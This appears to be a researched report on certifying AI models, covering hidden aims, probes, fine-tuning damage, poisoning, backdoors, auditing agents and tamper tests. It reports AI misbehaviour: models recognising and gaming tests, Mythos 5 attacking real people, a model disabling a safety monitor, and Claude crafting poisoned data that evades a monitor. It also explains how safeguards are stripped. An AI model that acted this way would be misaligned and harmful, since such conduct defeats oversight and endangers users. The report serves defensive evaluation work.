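| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful training data | Sources, licences and the law of a named country | Only with the developer's help | Fairly Trained, for licensing |
| Openness | Published files and their licences | Yes, though complete data are hard to prove | Model Openness Framework, Open Source AI Definition |
| Sound management | Records and interviews | Yes, where there is an organisation to audit | ISO/IEC 42001 |
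| Limited bias | Results for named groups on named tasks | Yes | AI Verify |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Answers to defined prompts, with and without attacks | Yes, for the tested file and setup | AILuminate |
| No dangerous ability | Serious attempts by experts to draw it out | In part | Government evaluations such as CAISI's |
| No hidden aims | Tests plus a reliable reading of the model's internals | Not yet | None |

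### Why passing a test says little about hidden aims

A hidden aim is a goal that a model pursues in some circumstances and conceals in others. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests suit bounded claims, such as a limit on bias, but cannot show that a model has no hidden aim. A model that conceals its aim during testing produces the same results as a model without a hidden aim.

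A little arithmetic shows why more testing may not help. Suppose a certifier believes before testing that 5% of models of a certain type have a hidden aim. If 80% of those would give themselves away in the test, the chance that a model which passes still has one is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

If they all recognise the test and behave well, the chance after a pass is still 5%. The certifier sees the same pass in both cases and usually doesn't know whether the 80% is realistic.

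Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Open weights largely solve the first problem, since anyone can download the certified file and rerun the tests, but they do not solve the second.

To find out whether governments ask for such proof, Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, codes and other instruments. Seventeen came from 13 jurisdictions after 2019, and four served as comparisons, including a vetoed California bill. They rated how much access to a model each instrument's accepted evidence would require, on a five-step scale from watching outputs to a state's own privileged access. They then compared this with the access that outside evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. They coded an instrument green if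 evaluators could already check its claims, amber if special arrangements could provide the missing access, and red if the necessary access was not in general use.

No instrument was green for all its claims. Three were red, sixteen were amber, Singapore's AI Verify was part green and part amber, and a UN resolution was given no colour. But the review supports the general argument better than it supports the individual colours. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, accepts developers' reports as evidence, and outsiders can read them. The law is rated red because the reports cannot prove the claims in them, which is more a judgement about evidence than about access. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that many of the instruments deliberately require careful procedures rather than proof.

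The worry that a model will recognise a test is realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reported. In the technical report behind AISI's article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected.

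A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's own report that bear more directly on behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how far, or in which direction, behaviour changed. Mythos 5.2 is a closed model, but if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by only a few months, their certifiers will soon have the same problem.

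A certifier can refuse a certificate because a model behaved badly in a test, even if the model appeared to think that nothing in the test was real. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In later simulations it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to hold this belief. A certifier cannot, however, promise that a model has no hidden aims because a test found none.

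### Looking inside the weights

With open weights, a certifier can partly get around the problem by examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and flags the text if the total is high enough. Researchers set the coefficients using examples they have labelled as honest or deceptive.

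Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Even with this accuracy, most alarms would be false if deception is rare. For example, if 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would raise at most 99 correct alarms and about 999 false ones. Investigators could use the alarms to choose which responses to check, but they would still have to judge each one.

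Outside evaluators seldom get the access to closed models that this work needs. Seth and Sankarapu propose sealed computing environments so that developers can grant access without giving away their weights, though they expect the largest models to remain inaccessible for now. They leave open-weight models for a separate analysis. Those models don't need a sealed environment, and the certifier of a derivative can often download the base model too and compare the two files layer by layer. But the certifier usually still lacks the training data. This may matter a lot, because in one blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools were much better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data.

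These methods have limits even when the certifier has full access to the model. A model represents more concepts than it has separate numbers to store them, so the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. A probe may therefore respond to something that often accompanies deception, such as a formal tone. It also tests only for the kinds of deception in its training examples. A developer who knows which probe a certifier uses could train a model to produce activations that the probe classifies as honest.

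Seth and Sankarapu would require three kinds of evidence to agree: a probe, an experiment that replaces some activations to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the minimum scores. They present this as a pilot and say governments should ask for narrower claims if it fails. Until the pilot succeeds, a certifier can publish what it found inside a model but should not certify that the model has no hidden aims.

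### What a mathematical certificate proves

Computer scientists also use the word "certificate" for a proof that a small change to an input cannot change a program's output. The best-known examples concern classifiers, such as a program that labels X-rays "tumour" or "clear". In randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019, the program labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and the most common label wins. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change smaller than

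R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is about 1.28 and R is 0.64. (The program estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high confidence and not absolute certainty.)

R measures the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by 0.64 / √150,528, or about 0.0017, which is less than half the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Each image needs its own calculation. The guarantee holds even when the label is wrong, so if the program misses a tumour, the proof only shows that it would also miss it in slightly different versions of that image.

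Kumar and colleagues developed a similar guarantee for chatbots in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a filter by adding gibberish to the end. The defence deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter will block the attack whenever it would have blocked that request alone. With d = 20, this takes 21 checks. The number of checks rises quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For up to two insertions in a prompt of 100 tokens, the filter has to check 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 versions.

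The proof covers only short insertions into requests that the filter already blocks, so it doesn't cover a harmful request that someone rewords, translates or spreads over ten messages. The filter is also separate from the chatbot's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. A certifier can usefully report such a guarantee with its limits, but "mathematically certified as safe" would be badly misleading.

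### Whose ethics, and for which use?

People would disagree about which results to want even if the tests were perfect. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* grades 17 models on respect for human rights, endorsement of democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model could probably meet both standards when asked about bomb-making, but not when asked how a country should choose its leaders. Since many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, certifiers elsewhere will face this conflict often.

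How values are weighted matters as well as which values are chosen. EuroSafeAI's preliminary results show three component scores for each model, and the overall score matches their simple average. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 71, 100 and 66, for an overall score of 79, while GPT-5.5 scores 59, 100 and 68, for an overall score of 76. GPT-5.5 would rank ahead if only the last component counted.

Fairness raises the same difficulty for purely mathematical reasons. Suppose a model screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. It accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups, so its error rates are equal. But it accepts 40 + 5 = 45 people from the first group and 16 + 8 = 24 from the second, so the acceptance rates differ. The share of accepted applicants who are qualified also differs, at 89% in the first group and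 67% in the second. When one group has a larger share of qualified applicants, no imperfect model can equalize all three measures. A tester can report all three, but someone else has to decide which one the law or the employer should prioritize.

A pass in one language is also weak evidence of how a model will perform in another. According to MLCommons, AILuminate's English and French tests were available in June 2026, but its Chinese and Hindi tests were still in development. Translating English prompts is not enough, because insults, laws and the ways people ask for dangerous things differ from place to place. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* sets "culturally grounded" evaluations as a goal. Until such tests exist for a language, a certificate should name the languages it covers and make no claims about others.

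Requirements also depend on the use. A school may want a model that refuses to write any code for breaking into computers, whereas a company that tests banks' defences needs that code. Raising every requirement to suit the most cautious user would not reliably make models safer. Stanford HAI reports recent studies in which training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

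One pass mark therefore cannot suit every country and use, though a common set of measurements could. A certifier could set a single limit for the few things nearly every legal system forbids, such as sexual material involving children. For everything else, it could publish the scores and let each country, profession or buyer set its own threshold. A school and a security company could then reach opposite decisions about a model from the same test results.

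## Testing a fine-tuned model before certifying it

Buyers can set their own thresholds only if the scores they compare are reliable. Fine-tuning makes this harder because it can weaken a model's safeguards and make its safety scores more erratic.

### Harmless training data can weaken safeguards

People sometimes remove a model's safeguards on purpose, but ordinary developers also damage them by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two innocuous public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses than before.

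*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how reliably this damage can be measured. The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 examples from Alpaca and, separately, on the same number from Dolly. Each run made five passes through the data (epochs), and they saved a copy of the model after each one. They did every run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, and ended up with 100 models.

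They then gave each model the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test with ten requests in each of 44 categories, from threats to unqualified medical advice. Another AI model judged whether each answer substantially helped with the request. A tested model's harmfulness score is the share of requests it fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Repeated tests of an unchanged model also gave different scores, which usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one test, a fine-tuned Llama refused to write insults about Asian students and scolded the user, but in another it answered the same request with racist abuse.

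Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which brought the total to 150 models. These models were only slightly more harmful than the original, so the damage seems to come mainly from the new content or its format rather than from the training process itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the closed model GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's website, its harmfulness score fell, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards. An insurer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers does not get those safeguards.

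*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports the same problem in other models. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks on a Llama 3 chat model to 75.4%. For another version, which had blocked every attack before fine-tuning, the rate rose to 59.6%. Qwen2.5 showed the same trend. The models' ability to answer science questions fell much less than their resistance to attacks, so a customer who checked only whether the model still did its job might not notice the problem.

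*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same Canadian group, reports more mixed results. The group fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic judge made by Meta, labelled harmful. For each task, it uses the version of the model that was most accurate at that task.

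| Model | Before fine-tuning | Maths problems | Science with reasoning | Science, multiple choice | Yes/no questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Qwen3 4B became much safer on three of the four tasks. The two very high figures, 48.7 and 35.8, are misleading. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

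Some training methods are designed to prevent the damage. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training, and uses the difference to correct fine-tuning changes that seem to undo that training. On maths problems, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 9.7% in the SafeLoRA version of Qwen3 8B that Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose as the most accurate on science with reasoning. A certifier should therefore test a model even if it was trained with a safer method.

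None of these experiments used a model as recent as Qwen3.8-27B. The damage has appeared in several generations of models, so newer ones are probably susceptible too, but the size of the damage is hard to predict.

### What unstable scores do to a pass mark

Suppose a standard allows a model to fulfil at most 5% of harmful requests, and a model's true rate is exactly 5%. In a test of 440 requests, it would fulfil 22 on average, but the count could easily fall anywhere from 13 to 31 (3% to 7%) by chance. If the pass mark were 22, the model would pass about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, a certifier should pass only models that fulfil at most 14 requests (3.2%).

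Retries make the problem worse. If a model has a 20% chance of passing each time, a developer who submits it five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of getting a certificate. Certifiers can prevent this by counting attempts, using new requests each time and combining the results of all attempts.

A certificate for an exact file covers only the model that one random seed produced, so it doesn't matter that another seed would have produced a worse one. Under a change control plan, however, retraining with a different seed can produce a noticeably worse file even if the data and settings stay the same, which is another reason to test after every change.

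The choice of test can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, after training on maths problems, gave fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench but more on another set of harmful prompts. They also compared Llama Guard with a judge that checks only whether the model complied, and for the smallest model the two often showed opposite trends. A standard therefore has to specify the prompts, the judge and the settings before anyone sees the results, or developers will be tempted to report whichever combination makes their model look best.

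### A test procedure

A tester should begin by giving the base model and the fine-tuned model the same requests, because comparing their answers to each request makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the base model fulfils 22 of 440 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model fulfils 32. If the models had been given different requests, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. But if they were given the same requests, and the fine-tuned model fulfils 16 that the base model refused and refuses 6 that the base model fulfilled, there is stronger evidence that it is more likely to fulfil harmful requests. If the 22 changes were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would be for the worse only about one time in 38.

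Next, the tester runs general safety tests, even if the product is narrow, because fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises reporting only one overall rate of misbehaviour, since it hides which behaviours changed. Eighteen harmful answers on SORRY-Bench could be one in each of 18 categories, or answers to nearly every request in two categories. The tester should also check that the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. People can then read the high-perplexity answers instead of relying on an automatic judge.

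The tester then checks that the model is safe for its intended use, even if it has a good reputation in that field. Fine-tuned medical models, for example, are sometimes less safe than their base models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with their Qwen3 base models. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

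These tests should use the format of the real product. If a model answers only multiple-choice questions, the tester can rewrite harmful requests as multiple-choice questions. The tester also has to measure whether the model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

The tester then repeats the tests with different settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. A temperature of 0 is supposed to remove the randomness, but testing each prompt once may still not be enough. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt 100 times at that temperature on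 a small Google model, and about 5.5% of the answers were failures.

Testing a model at three temperatures, with three system prompts, in two compressed versions and with five repeats takes 90 rounds, which for SORRY-Bench means 39,600 answers. Computers can generate and score these cheaply, but the answers provide less evidence than answers to 39,600 different requests would.

The last two steps are to inspect the training data and to search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Both steps guard against developers who may be dishonest, whereas the earlier steps mainly catch accidental problems.

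### How many clean tests are enough

Some failures are so serious that a certifier wants to see none at all. If a model fails a fraction p of the time, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A certifier who wants to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the model fails once, the certifier needs about 47,000 tests in total to show the same thing.

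Current public tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. A model with no failures on that set has an upper bound on its failure rate of 0.14%, or about one in 700. On AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries would still have a 59% chance of passing every AdvBench prompt.

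Even one failure in 10,000 may be too many. At that rate, a popular model that received a million harmful requests would answer about 100 of them.

The automatic judge also makes errors. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, people must read about 300 answers to confirm that a model passed all 30,000 tests. If it misses a fifth of harmful answers, the certifier needs 37,500 tests instead.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the 30,000 tests count as only 300, and the bound is 1%. Published results often can't be used to calculate a bound. A reported "0%", for example, can't be turned into one without the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at how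 AI companies report zero or near-zero failures. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The tester estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each request, even when that probability is tiny, rather than only counting failures. The tester then extrapolates from the riskiest requests to estimate the highest probability of a harmful answer among a billion requests. The method works only if the test requests resemble those that people will send later.

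The 3/n rule depends on the same assumption, which attackers violate by choosing their inputs. A model might misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular string of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so 30,000 ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the trigger. Whoever planted it could cause the misbehavior every time, even though the failure rate among ordinary users is practically zero.

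An attacker can also succeed without a trigger. If a harmful request works once in 10,000 tries, someone running the model at home can try it 10,000 times and have a 63% chance of at least one success. A certifier should publish the 3/n bound as applying to ordinary use and report attempts by skilled attackers separately.

### Training data that looks clean

Inspecting the training data helps prevent accidents. *DataShield* (2026) scores harmless examples by how far they shift a model's internal activity towards compliance. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples with the lowest scores were safer than the original models. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. A developer could use findings like these to replace the worst examples before training.

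Inspection is much weaker evidence when someone is trying to hide something. Reading a sample is unlikely to find a small amount of poisoned data, which is data someone has added to make a model misbehave. In earlier research that Clarke and colleagues cite, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, no matter how much clean data the dataset contained. If an inspector reads 1,000 random documents from a dataset of 10 million, the chance of seeing any of the 250 is about 2.5%.

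An automatic screen can check all of the training data, but an attacker may learn to get past it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without being flagged by a monitor. Claude could practise against the monitor, which was similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and it succeeded when given enough attempts.

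The exercise deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a public repository could easily give attackers the same advantage. If it publishes its screening program so that honest developers can check their data, attackers can use the program to practise evading it. Limiting the number of checks per applicant and keeping part of the screen secret would help, but would make the process somewhat less transparent.

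Rewriting the data may not prevent poisoning either. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, describes an attack that survived very strong filters and a complete paraphrase of the data.

The same examples can also be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. An ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users by a model without the German instruction, the new model gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael, but never did so for anyone else.

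Clarke and colleagues suggest that training mostly links the German habit to the number task. The name and the task always appear together in the 5,000 lists, so nothing in those lists shows which of them goes with the habit. Ordinary questions don't involve the task, so the habit doesn't show. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, which leaves only the name to link the habit to.

The same happened with misbehaviour. The researchers took examples of a model cheating to pass a grading program, each with an instruction to cheat. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when that instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the model before this training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. With a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a routine safety test would have found nothing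 unusual.

These experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, with data built for the purpose, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in large models. Still, a certifier needs to inspect the complete set of training data and test the resulting model, because datasets that each pass inspection may be unsafe in combination.

### Searching for backdoors

A tester who has the training data can look for unusual names, phrases or codes and try them on the model. Without the data, the tester has to guess the trigger. (A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them raises a similar problem.)

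A base model can also contain misbehaviour that no prompt will trigger until someone fine-tunes it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test based only on a model's answers can rule this out, because models with different weights can give identical answers but respond differently to training.

A tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, one after the other, returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 0.1 and 10, so no test of outputs can distinguish the two versions. If one training step then lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other, the weights in the first version become 0.99 and 0.99, and the output is about 98% of the input. In the second version, the weight of 0.1 falls by 0.01 × 10 to 0, so the output is always 0.

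Bakman and colleagues built language models that passed the standard safety tests but became badly misaligned after a single training step on harmless data. They had to train the models specially for this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. Still, certifying a base model doesn't establish that its derivatives are safe, even when the fine-tuner is honest and careful. A certifier can fine-tune a copy of the base model on several kinds of harmless data and retest it. This would catch crude versions of the problem, but not misalignment that only a particular dataset triggers.

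### What an auditing agent can catch

Inspecting data and searching for backdoors take a lot of skilled work, which an AI system might be able to do. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read and summarise the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run safety tests and write small programs. At the end of each audit, it gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

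The researchers prepared eight malicious models using published attacks, including backdoors, secret codes and small amounts of harmful data buried in ordinary text. They also prepared five benign models. They ran over 1,400 audits, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. The agent caught 56.2% of the malicious models with all the tools and a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of benign audits.

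If a repository received 10,000 models, 100 of them malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of the malicious models at these rates and miss 44. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the 9,900 benign models, or 99. Only 36% of the 155 flagged models would be malicious, so a person would have to examine each one before the repository accused anybody. At a day per model, this would take one reviewer less than a year.

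The models that pass are a bigger worry. About 9,845 would pass, including the 44 malicious ones. A model that passes would have about a 0.45% chance of being malicious, down from 1% before the audit, which is an improvement but a weak guarantee.

The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain, because the 1% figure comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. The true rate could be from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or about 3 to 540 false alarms in the example. The uncertainty is even greater because the 100 audits covered only five models. If the researchers had set the threshold high enough to avoid that one false alarm, the detection rate would have dropped from 56.2% to 6.2%.

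Some false alarms were partly justified. The agent sometimes gave high scores to two benign models. One was trained on Kashmiri text and occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. The other was trained on Alpaca, which can accidentally weaken safeguards. An agent that looks for malicious fine-tuning will also find accidental damage, which a certifier would want to know about too.

Agents without access to the training data caught far fewer malicious models. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that could only question the models caught 1.4% of the malicious ones, and an agent that could only run a standard safety test caught 19.4%. Egler and colleagues designed the agent for companies such as OpenAI, which fine-tune models on data their customers upload. Someone who uploads a finished open-weight model can withhold the training data or supply a cleaned-up version. A certifier should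 therefore require the data, in confidence if necessary, and look for evidence that the developer used it.

Combining several audits looks promising. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each model and an eleventh review their reports. With only the training data and the ability to question the models, the agents together caught 49.4% of the malicious models with no false alarms, while a single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%. Auditing agents that run on newer models than Claude Sonnet 4 may well do better, though attackers can use newer models too.

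Audits can also expose sabotage. In one of the transcripts Anthropic has published, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor instead switched off all of the monitor's misalignment detection. But the sabotage was overt, which Anthropic calls the work's main limitation, and subtler sabotage would be harder to catch.

A certifier can estimate how many malicious models it misses by secretly planting some among the real submissions. Anthropic's AuditBench provides 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours for testing auditors. Attackers can also study public examples, so a certifier would need to build some of its own and keep them secret.

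## Testing how an open-weight model behaves after tampering

Safety testers normally examine a model as its developer released it. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, and someone who wants to misuse it has good reason to. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the model scored about zero on a test of long answers about making biological weapons, because it refused the questions. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that after OpenAI's own researchers trained the model to answer, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

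A model can score zero on a test because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. The difference matters a lot to a certifier worried about misuse, because other people can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. Tampering means changing a model's weights or operation to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. A tamper test measures what the model can do after an evaluator has tried to tamper with it.

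### Why the released file says little about the worst use

Removing refusals can be very cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Many attackers can avoid even that cost by downloading one of the thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

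Casper and colleagues point out that an open-weight model may pass through many hands in several countries before it causes harm, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. The developer also loses control over the model's filters and copies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues also think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make tampering harder. If they are right, certifiers should not call any model tamper-proof.

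Tests that only send prompts and read answers cannot assess the risks of modification, as the UK AI Security Institute points out. Full access to the model allows a better estimate of the worst case, and open weights give every certifier that access.

A certifier can also use a tamper test to learn about a model's derivatives, which an ordinary evaluation of the base model doesn't allow. If skilled testers spend $100,000 trying to make a model dangerous and fail, a hobbyist's $500 derivative probably isn't dangerous in the same way, unless the hobbyist has data that the testers lacked.

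### How well safeguards hold up

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, with up to about 8 billion weights each, against nine kinds of tampering. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller, more specific and more convincing help. For each model and each kind of tampering, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

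All 21 models failed, each with a worst score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did no better in a shorter trial, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

Without the condition about general knowledge, one tampered version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, but its accuracy on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its help would probably have been worthless. Even with the condition, a high score mainly shows that a model complies with harmful requests. The smallest model in the study, with 0.6 billion weights, is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker even if it never refuses. A certifier therefore has to measure dangerous abilities as well as refusals.

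Some developers use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues tested five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had such training, then applied seven defences to each of three models. No defence both withstood all the attacks and left the model useful. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score of one published version by 0.12, but that version scored about 18% on the knowledge test before tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

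Defences look much better in the papers that introduce them. Fine-tuning proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. (A step may use a dozen or more examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.)

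An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how such a gap can arise. They tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, and it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, none of the defended models in this experiment scored below 0.82. A developer who published only the first result would mislead buyers without saying anything false.

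A common test would prevent this, but researchers have not agreed on one. They measure an attacker's effort in steps, tokens, computing power or working time, and a small change in an attack's settings can decide whether it succeeds. *TamperBench* is an attempt at a shared framework. Casper and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of it, say no framework yet covers the full range of tampering, which includes merging and compression as well as fine-tuning. They also worry that developers will add superficial safeguards that do well in tests but fail elsewhere, which is another reason for a certifier to keep some tests secret.

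### What developers disclose

Casper and colleagues also read the technical report or model card for the most popular model from each of ten organisations. These were the organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. Six of the ten documents mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, releasing the model in stages, or ways to trace copies. Only the document for gpt-oss reported a tamper test.

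Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have done work that its model card doesn't mention. The Future of Life Institute was more direct in its July 2025 index of AI companies, which listed open-weight releases from DeepSeek, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

The review uses download figures from 15 October 2025, so it doesn't cover models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, and some later developers may have reported tamper tests. But in 2026, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point still criticized developers for measuring safety privately against their own standards, and called for tests of resistance to tampering before open release.

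### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

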